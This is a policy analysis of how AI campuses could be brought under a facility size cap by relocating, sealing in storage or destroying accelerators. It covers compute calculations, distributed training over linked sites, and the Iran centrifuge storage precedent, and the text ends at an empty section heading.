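# Removing, storing or destroying accelerators to bring AI campuses under a size cap

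## What an AI campus above a size cap would have to remove

A facility cap is an agreed upper limit on how much AI computing hardware a single site may hold. No international agreement to set one is known to be in force. It is one of several proposals to slow or control the most capable AI systems by limiting the hardware they need, since chips, unlike software, are expensive, physical and countable. Some existing sites would exceed any cap low enough to have an effect, and their owners would have to remove working chips to comply.

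The owner could deal with the excess accelerators in one of three ways. Redistribution would move them to other sites that stay under the cap. Storage under seal would take them out of use but keep them intact, with seals, cameras or inspectors to reveal any access. Verified destruction would make them permanently unusable by an agreed method, with another party or an international body confirming it. How many chips the owner would have to remove, and which ones, depends on what counts toward the cap.

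### From the chip to the campus

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the familiar kinds. Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, and the servers are mounted in a rack, a steel cabinet about as tall as a person. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 of the company's B300 chips, connected so closely that software can treat the whole rack as one machine. Longer, slower links, mostly optical fibre, join racks into a cluster. An AI campus is a site with one or more data centre buildings that share power and networking, and it may hold one cluster or several.

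The links matter because chips must constantly exchange results to train a large model. An operator could therefore satisfy a rule about clusters by cutting cables and leaving every chip in place. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's long essay on AI policy, *Keep the Future Human*, describes a subtler version, in which each chip has a built-in list of the only other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of any cluster. A facility cap is cruder because it counts every chip on the site, connected or not, so the operator has to remove chips unless the drafters decide that sealed ones do not count.

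### What the cap counts

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, because a simple chip count treats a five-year-old accelerator the same as a new one. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. In January 2026 the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion and a B300 about 5 quadrillion, so one B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

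A treaty could also state the limit directly in operations per second, usually written FLOP/s for floating-point operations per second. It would then need to specify the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about thirty times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would permit about 50,000 H100s if the drafters meant 8-bit operations, 100,000 if they meant 16-bit and 1.5 million if they meant 32-bit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation.

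Megawatts are the unit that outsiders can check most easily, since power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. They are also the unit that rewards efficiency. Take an invented campus with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s. With its share of the server, each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and each B300 about 1.9, so the site holds 200,000 chips, draws 320 megawatts and amounts to 350,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose the cap is half of that, in one unit or another, and the operator wants to keep as much capacity as possible:

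| Cap | What the operator keeps | Capacity left (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | every B300 | 250,000 |
| 160 megawatts | about 84,000 B300s | about 210,000 |
| 175,000 H100-equivalents | 70,000 B300s, or another mix of equal capacity | 175,000 |

Under the megawatt cap, the operator removes all the H100s first, because they do the least computing per watt, then some of the B300s, and ends up with half the power and 60% of the capacity. A cap on the number of chips removes even less capacity. Only the third cap halves the computing, and even there the operator would probably keep the newer chips, which cost less to run. The unit also doesn't count the B300's speed on 4-bit arithmetic, which is about three times higher again and which the H100 doesn't support. The operator of a mixed campus would therefore likely remove the oldest chips first, whatever the treaty counted.

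The choice of unit also determines which campuses the cap covers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates IT power, the power capacity of the computing hardware alone. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had the most, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. By Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 is the largest of the three at 1.1 million, followed by Abilene at 1.0 million and New Carlisle at 0.82 million. A cap of 900 megawatts of IT power would therefore cover New Carlisle but not Abilene, while a cap of 900,000 H100-equivalents would cover Abilene but not New Carlisle.

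### A one-gigawatt campus, step by step

To compare the three routes, this section uses a reference campus with 1 gigawatt of total power, about the scale of the largest sites of 2026, filled with a single kind of rack, the GB300 NVL72. That rack is a reasonable choice because the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue at the start of the year, as The Decoder reported.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
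|---|---|---|
| Total site power | assumed | 1,000 MW |
| Take off cooling and power losses | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Take off network, storage and general-purpose racks | 714 MW × 0.9 | 643 MW |
| Accelerator racks | 643 MW ÷ 140 kW | about 4,600 |
| Accelerators | 4,600 × 72 | 331,200 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 331,200 × 2.5 | 828,000 |

The 1.4 in the second row is the peak power-usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power when cooling demand is highest. Epoch AI uses 1.2 by default for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. With a ratio of 1.2, the same site would hold about 964,000 H100-equivalents. The 10% for other racks is an assumption, and 140 kilowatts is a round figure for a GB300 rack under full load.

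Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that Abilene will have 1.2 gigawatts of power and 1.0 million H100-equivalents at completion, or 833,000 per gigawatt, which is within 1% of the reference campus. Starting from IT power instead, the same steps give 0.95 million H100-equivalents for Abilene's 824 megawatts and 1.09 million for Colossus 2, both close to Epoch AI's figures. The steps fail for New Carlisle, where they give 1.2 million against Epoch AI's 0.82 million. Amazon equips that site with its own Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt, and the capacity figure is also some months older than the power figure.

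The good matches are weaker evidence than they look. Where Epoch AI knows a site's chips, it calculates IT power from the number of chips and the power draw of each server, so the two calculations share some assumptions. Epoch AI also reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. A gigawatt of current Nvidia hardware probably represents between 600,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

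An illustrative cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which no government has proposed, would equal the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since. Its timeline, which includes projections, shows about thirty sites at or above the cap by the end of November 2026.

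The reference campus could keep 555 full racks, or 39,960 chips, which total 99,900 H100-equivalents, just under the limit. It would have to remove the other 4,045 racks, which hold 291,240 accelerators equal to 728,100 H100-equivalents, or 88% of the site's total. Because the campus has only one kind of chip, the operator gains nothing by choosing which chips to remove.

### Who has proposed limiting a site

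Most proposals for controlling AI hardware limit something other than the size of a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories that range from on-site inspectors to caps on chip production, and none of them is a cap on how much one site may hold. The category that concerns where chips sit is consolidation, which means gathering chips into monitored facilities so that inspectors can watch them and, as a last resort, cut the power from a single point. A facility cap can work against this, because breaking up the largest concentrations of computing can increase the number of sites that need monitoring.

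Miotti's treaty would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and require states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. A campus of any size would remain legal as long as nobody used it to develop a system above that limit.

A site cap would give inspectors more time to catch violations of such a rule. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any AI output, including training. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the reference campus would reach that ceiling in 14 days at full speed. If the campus were cut to 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would take 116 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so both figures are too low, but the ratio holds. Inspectors who might miss a violation at the full-size campus would have months to notice one at the smaller campus.

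Keep the Future Human's second limit is closer to a hardware cap. It allows a model to compute its outputs at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* say that for one neural network running steadily, this rate is about the speed of the whole cluster it runs on, so in practice the limit caps the cluster that may serve a single model. A campus could still hold eight such clusters, each running something different. The appendixes also require any fast-linked cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to obtain regular permission from a remote "governor", but this requirement sets no maximum size.

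*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s by Aguirre's conversion). This is not a cap, because a licensed site may grow. The group's larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Its published summary contains no compute figure, but Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a 2025 text by Miotti and colleagues, probably a version of the same plan. If that limit applies to sites, it would allow about 10,000 H100s in one place, a tenth of the illustrative cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a much lower threshold and would regulate clusters of 16 or more H100-equivalents.

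No known law requires the owner of an AI campus to shrink it, and the American bills of 2026 would not obviously do so either. The best known is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, before its full text was public, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent systems and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Both provisions govern what people may do with chips, but don't require companies to remove chips they have already installed.

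The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier bill from Senator Bernie Sanders dated March, does regulate sites. In the text from his office, it covers data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, and also any above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks built for 20 kilowatts or more. The reference campus has fifty times the 20-megawatt threshold. But the moratorium clause stops construction and upgrading until Congress passes further laws, so a campus would stay at its present size and its racks could keep running.

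### Two questions for each route

If an agreement ordered the 4,045 racks removed, the buildings, transformers and cooling for nearly 880 megawatts would remain, and someone could fill them again. How quickly each route can be undone therefore matters. If the chips still exist, this depends on the reinstallation time, which is the time needed to put them back into operation, and if they don't, it depends on the time needed to make or buy replacements.

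The method of removal also affects what other parties must check afterwards. Once an inspector has watched a chip being shredded, it needs no further checks. A chip in a warehouse needs monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts. A chip moved to a smaller site may be able to rejoin its old cluster without moving again, if a fast enough link connects the two sites.

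## Moving chips to smaller sites: the example of linked data centres

If the reference campus's chips were moved to smaller sites, how much they could still do together would depend on the links between those sites. Microsoft has built the best-known example of such links, which connect two AI data centres that it describes as parts of one system.

### Fairwater

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data centre near Atlanta, Georgia, to one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The two sites, which share a design Microsoft calls Fairwater, are roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory*). Atlanta had started operating that October (Microsoft, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*), but Microsoft didn't finish its first Wisconsin data centre until June 2026 (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). The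 linked system was therefore still at least partly a plan when Microsoft announced it. Microsoft has started on a second Wisconsin data centre, and the village board has approved up to 15 (Lehr, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, 2026).

Either site would exceed the illustrative cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that one Fairwater GPU building draws about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company still linked the sites because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The link is part of Microsoft's AI WAN (wide-area network), an optical network reserved for AI work. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States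 in a year. It doesn't give the link's capacity, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the plan at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10,000. Neighbouring Fairwater buildings have faster links. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that a network of one petabit (1,000 terabits) per second would connect a second building near Atlanta to the first.

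The network carries work for OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence Team and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to TechInformed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel that one training job could use all the sites together, and that the same chips would also generate data and answer users. He was describing the system's intended use. *Infinite scale* names no model that Microsoft trained across both sites and gives no measured loss of speed, so evidence on how well such training works has to come from other sources.

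### One training step across several sites

Inside a cluster, the chips usually divide up the calculations of the model itself, and even tens of metres of extra fibre then cause a measurable delay, as Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* points out. Work divided in this way would be very slow over 700 miles. The operator can divide the training data instead and give each site a complete copy of the model. In the scheme that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes, a step of training then goes like this:

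1. The operator splits a batch of data among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and computes an update, which is a small correction to every parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets).
3. The sites exchange their updates and average them.
4. Each site applies the same average to its copy, so that all the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

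Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model this way across several nearby buildings.

The third point is where linking distant sites adds time. At two bytes per parameter, the update for a one-trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second, or about 0.05 seconds at the 300 terabits per second planned for Fairwater. The distance itself adds much less. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 1,400-mile round trip takes around 11 milliseconds.

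How much a 1.6-second pause slows training depends on how long the computing in each step takes. In a very large hypothetical run modelled by Epoch AI, each step takes about five seconds. Pausing for 1.6 seconds after each step would make training take about a third longer, while pausing for 0.05 seconds would add 1%.

That imagined run is much more ambitious than Fairwater. It would use 10 gigawatts and 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites, next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, to train a model of 72 trillion parameters. About 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites at 6,000 terabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds and that the whole run would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built it, but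 in the nearest real test that Epoch AI mentions, from May 2025, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, nearly the distance between the Fairwater sites.

### Exchanging updates less often

A fast private link turns out to be optional. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in which each site trains alone for many steps before it contacts the others. It then compares its current parameters with the ones it started from, and the difference is its update. For M sites, the shared update is:

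average update = (1/M) × the sum, over all sites, of (old parameters − the site's new parameters)

The sites feed the shared update into a second optimiser, a rule for adjusting parameters, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. This gives much better models than simply averaging the sites' models. DiLoCo let sites work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

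Two later versions deal with the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in fragments while training continues, so the link never carries the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites run at different speeds (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets a stalled site catch up later.

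For the trillion-parameter model, with steps of five seconds, the link would need roughly these speeds:

| How often the sites exchange updates | Interval | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, with at most 5% added to training time | 5 seconds | 64 terabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, as in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments | 2 minutes | 133 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps | 8 minutes | 32 gigabits per second |
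| Every 500 steps, the most in the original DiLoCo tests | 42 minutes | 6.4 gigabits per second |

The last three rows assume that the data flows steadily in the background. A 10-gigabit line, Epoch AI's example of a business internet connection, could carry the traffic in the bottom row.

The known experiments with these methods involve models with far fewer than a trillion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for training models of more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow links. Nous Research has worked on a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, over the public internet, and in December 2025 Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model the same way. Google DeepMind's test used a smaller model but is closer to the case of a company with several sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions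 of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

There is less agreement about how much efficiency these methods lose. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues, estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training computation by 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same study for the more favourable finding that the methods improve as models grow and in some settings beat ordinary training. In 2026 Douillard and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on eight separate groups of chips, using models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and found the same performance at every size. They report average accuracies of 64.1% for training on separate groups and 64.4% for ordinary training.

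These findings may be compatible, because a model trained with a third less computation can score nearly as well on a benchmark. The factor of 1.5 is the more cautious figure for planning.

Some kinds of training hardly need the links. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation, and machines elsewhere can do it with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 with the output of more than 800 scattered machines, and generating the attempts took four times as much computation as training on them.

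### What a cap on sites would leave possible

Under the illustrative cap, the reference campus would become nine sites, the original and eight others, with all 828,000 H100-equivalents still running. If the operator linked the sites with slow connections that reduced performance by a factor of 1.5, the chips could together do the work of about 540,000 H100-equivalents on one campus, more than five times what the cap allows at one site. With fast fibre, the loss might be 5%.

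Inspectors would also lose nearly all the extra warning time the cap provides. At full speed, nine sites on fast fibre would reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days, compared with 116 days for a single site at the cap. A site cap without a limit on links or on total holdings would therefore do little to prevent large training runs. Operators would mostly move their chips to other sites, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals, out of the area covered by the 1990 CFE Treaty on conventional weapons in Europe.

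The agreement could instead limit the links between sites. A limit of one terabit per second would rule out step-by-step exchange for the largest models, but it would allow every form of DiLoCo in the table. To stop those as well, the limit would have to be lower than the speed of an ordinary business connection, and a site that serves customers needs some connection to the outside. Inspectors would also have trouble checking such a low limit, because a few gigabits per second could pass for normal traffic. A 6,000-terabit link, by comparison, takes about 240 large switches at each site, which an inspector could hardly overlook. The MIRI draft instead has a rule against splitting clusters.

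A limit on an owner's total chip holdings avoids the problem of a company linking its own data centres. The company could no longer comply by moving chips among its sites, and would have to sell, store or destroy the excess.

According to Epoch AI, linking sites adds points of failure to the network, complicates the software for scheduling and saving progress, and requires separate permits and workforces for each location. A single campus can also adopt any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites for these reasons and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place. But that forecast assumes companies are free to build large sites. Under a cap, the alternative to linked sites would be a much smaller run, and an overhead of 5%, or even 50%, is easier to accept than losing 88% of the chips.

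The objection about reliability has also weakened. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stall the whole system, and in a very large system some chip is nearly always failing. Douillard and colleagues simulated this on the assumption that each chip fails about once a year. With 300,000 chips, slightly fewer than the reference campus has, a single tightly coupled system spent 80% of its time on useful work, while eight loosely coupled groups spent 96%. This gain may offset part of what an operator loses by splitting a run, but the operator could also form eight groups on one campus, so it isn't a reason to move chips to smaller sites. Loose coupling would also make a violation harder to interrupt, because inspectors who shut down one site would slow the run without ending it. In another experiment, the researchers raised the number of groups from four to as many as sixteen during parts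 of a run, then removed the extra ones, and the training continued.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. This is weak evidence of what a company under a cap could do, because the volunteers and small firms behind those runs were limited mainly by a shortage of chips, and the company would have plenty.

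### Finding and watching smaller sites

Outsiders already follow the biggest campuses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them through satellite images and building permits. Smaller sites draw less power and look more like other buildings. In the notes to their draft, the MIRI authors judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. At 1,000 they call the matter unclear, and below 100 they expect it to become quite difficult. They count in Nvidia H100s, so their steps can serve as possible caps for the reference campus:

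| Cap per site (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed | Power of a full site | Capacity if linked | Finding such a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 | 121 MW | about 540,000 | easy |
| 10,000 | 84 | 12 MW | about 350,000 | probably easy |
| 1,000 | 920 | 1.1 MW | about 220,000 | unclear |
| 100 | 8,280 | 0.12 MW | about 140,000 | difficult |

The fourth column uses an extrapolation by Epoch AI, which applies the factor of 1.5 again for every eightfold increase in the number of sites. Epoch AI calls this naive, and the lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones. The bottom row may not be possible for a large model, because one GB300 rack counts as 180 H100-equivalents. The operator would have to break up the racks, and each site might be too small to train a complete copy of the model. Even so, it is clear enough that a lower cap reduces what the linked chips can do. Lowering it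 from 100,000 to 1,000 would remove perhaps 60% of that capacity and multiply the number of sites to inspect by a hundred.

If the owner declares where each rack is going, inspectors can follow it there and record its arrival, so at first they wouldn't have to search for the sites. It would be harder later to confirm that the chips are still in place at 84 or 920 addresses, and to spot an undeclared site that looks much like the declared ones. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider such fears overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centres that matter. Inspectors could then check the companies' records as well as the sites themselves. That argument is strongest when the chips stay with the same owner, and weaker if a limit on total holdings leads companies to sell their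 surplus to many small buyers.

### Which buildings can take the racks

Most existing data centres couldn't run the relocated racks. A Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, and a row of them 1,360, according to Microsoft. Ordinary halls, which blow cold air past the servers, typically allow around 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack. Air can't carry heat away from such densely packed chips fast enough, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on them. Leaving empty floor between the racks wouldn't help, because the heat builds up inside each one. The receiving site needs pipes, pumps, a plant to get rid of the heat, and much heavier power cables. Even at Fairwater, Microsoft keeps storage and ordinary servers in a separate air-cooled building, according to Glenn Lockwood.

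Each full site under the illustrative cap would hold 555 racks and need to remove nearly 80 megawatts of heat. Finding electricity may be easier than housing and cooling the racks. Epoch AI identified 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and notes that utilities often prefer several moderate customers to one enormous one. But requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and a 121-megawatt site, though below that size, could still wait years.

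Older chips would be easier to place. Many H100s are in conventional eight-chip servers that can be air-cooled. They would still be useful in a linked system, since Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs at once and matched the quality of fully synchronised training. Smaller buyers also tend to want conventional servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the typical customer wants 64 to 8,000 GPUs in such servers, and that customers look for GB200 or GB300 racks much less often.

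The reference campus has only GB300 racks, so its operator would need eight liquid-cooled sites before it could use all 4,045 excess racks again. Nadella expects Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin Ultra chips to need very different cooling, so halls built for those chips might not suit the GB300 racks either. If the cap took effect before the new sites were ready, the operator would have to store the racks in a warehouse, and other parties would want to know that the racks stayed there.

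## Storage under seal: Iran's removed centrifuges

Iran's stored uranium centrifuges are the closest precedent for keeping working racks in a monitored warehouse. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges from its enrichment plants and stored them intact, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked that they stayed in storage. The agreement provided for fifteen years of checks, but Iran stopped them after five, and the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

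### What the agreement capped

A centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a very fast rotor, which moves the heavier uranium-238 outward and leaves the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe about 160 to 170 together into a cascade. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, while fuel for most power reactors contains a few per cent and weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, much as the same accelerators can train a permitted or a forbidden model. Negotiators therefore limited the centrifuges as well as the uranium.

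Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The usual measure of those limits was breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the agreement, the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

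| Plant and type | Installed in 2015 | Allowed under the JCPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 (first generation) | about 15,500 | 5,060 |
| Natanz, IR-2m (second generation) | about 1,000 | none |
| Fordow, IR-1 | about 3,000 | 1,044, none enriching uranium |
| Total | about 19,500 | 6,104 |

A pilot plant at Natanz held nearly 400 more advanced machines for tests. Only about 9,900 of Iran's centrifuges were enriching uranium, so Iran could make a large part of the cut by giving up machines it wasn't using.

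### Emptying the halls

Iran started removing centrifuges on 18 October 2015. In about a month it took 4,112 IR-1s out of Hall A at Natanz, or roughly 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015). It also removed 160 IR-2m's from the same hall, at only six a day, and dismantled 258 IR-1s at Fordow. Davenport's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (2015) points out that none of these 4,530 machines had been enriching uranium.

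Technical limits apparently did not cause the slow start on the IR-2m's. About 850 of them remained in mid-November. By 16 January 2016, when the agreement took effect, the IAEA had confirmed that every excess machine from the main Natanz plant was in storage, according to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*. So Iran must have removed about 14 IR-2m's a day, on average, in the last two months. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran removed about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2m's from that plant in 90 days. It had strong reasons to hurry, because it would get no sanctions relief until the IAEA certified the work.

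Iran had a year longer to remove equipment from Fordow. Inspectors verified on 15 January 2017 that it had moved the equipment to Natanz within the deadline (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of what it had.

*Annex I* of the agreement, as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to remove much of the equipment that connected the centrifuges as well as the centrifuges themselves. Otherwise, Iran could have plugged them back in. At Natanz, Iran had to remove the pipework that carried uranium gas to and from each surplus cascade, including its valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters, which control the speed of the motors. It also had to remove equipment from one of the stations that collect the enriched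 gas. At Fordow, it had to remove almost everything from one wing, including the electrical cabling, the control cabinets, the vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood.

Nearly all of this went to Hall B of the underground plant at Natanz. The plant had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges, so it had enough space. But Iran owned the building, and most of the stored machines had come from another hall in the same plant.

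The agreement did require Iran to disable a few things permanently. At the pilot plant, Iran removed the rotors from one cascade of IR-1s and injected epoxy resin into its pipes. At the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, it removed the core vessel and filled the openings with concrete. The negotiators evidently knew how to require permanent disablement, but they chose storage for almost all the centrifuges.

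### The rules of the store

Annex I has several time limits, which run from January 2016:

| Rule | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1s at the main Natanz plant | 10 years |
| No new IR-1s unless the stored stock falls to 500 | 10 years |
| At most 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, and no uranium enrichment there | 15 years |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges and infrastructure | 15 years |
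| Access for inspectors to Natanz, daily if they ask | 15 years |
| Electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, the key parts for new centrifuges | 20 years |

Inspectors were to verify that stored machines "remain in storage, and are only used to replace failed or damaged centrifuges". Replacement was one for one and within the same type. When an IR-1 broke, inspectors confirmed the failure before Iran removed the machine, and Iran could then take one IR-1 from Hall B. If the stock fell to 500, Iran could resume production to keep 500 in reserve, but no faster than machines were failing.

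Iran would have taken decades to use up its stored IR-1 centrifuges as spares. In roughly three months of 2020 it drew 96 from storage for Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). It built no replacement IR-1s in that time because it had no need to. If that rate was typical, Iran needed about 380 a year, and a stock of some 12,000 would have lasted more than thirty years. The store gave Iran a large supply of free spares, which the operator of an AI campus would probably want too, since accelerators also fail.

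Iran could also expect to use some of its stored machines again. *Uranium* describes an unpublished plan under which Iran would replace the 5,060 IR-1s with a few thousand IR-2m's or IR-4s (another advanced model) by the end of the thirteenth year. Iran was giving up its IR-2m's for about a decade, so it had a reason to look after them in the meantime.

### How seals, cameras and counts work together

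Inspectors could not stand in Hall B for fifteen years. They relied on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are and of every change. It starts with a count. Inspectors list the items, where possible by serial number, and then close the room or container with seals, which show whether anyone has opened it. Cameras record what happens in places where people still need to work. At each later visit, inspectors check the seals, review the images and compare any withdrawals with the paperwork. If everything agrees, they know the current stock without counting all of it again:

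machines in storage now = machines at the first count + confirmed arrivals − confirmed withdrawals

The 96 centrifuges withdrawn as replacements in 2020 belong in the last term. Each was matched by a failed machine, so the withdrawals didn't weaken the IAEA's knowledge of what was left.

Electronic seals let inspectors notice a problem sooner. Those in Iran transmitted their status to inspectors within the nuclear site, so inspectors didn't have to visit each one. The sites also collected measurements automatically, but according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, another chapter of the Belfer guide, the IAEA could not send the data directly to its headquarters in Vienna, although it does so from some other countries.

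A gap in the inspectors' record is harder to repair at a factory than at a closed store. At a store, they can count the machines again and check for missing serial numbers, so they will know if a machine has gone, though they may not learn where. At a factory, they have no list to check against, because they don't know how many machines it made while they were away. That is why the JCPOA also required Iran to declare its whole stock of rotor tubes and bellows and let the IAEA number and count it.

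The verification work was cheap for what it covered. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) puts the extra cost of all verification under the agreement at €9.2 million a year. If the IAEA had spent all of that on Hall B, it would have come to about €700 a year per stored centrifuge, but the money also paid for wider inspections and for monitoring uranium mines, heavy water and centrifuge production. The number of IAEA staff working on Iran had more than doubled from its pre-2014 level.

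As far as anyone has reported, storage worked as intended while Iran allowed the monitoring. In 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, the Associated Press' *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog* reported that the IAEA still had all the stored equipment under continuous monitoring. The IAEA was able to report the same in June 2020, when the pandemic forced it to charter aircraft to get inspectors into the country. By then Iran was breaking many of the other limits and had taken some machines out of storage while inspectors watched.

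### What Iran put back

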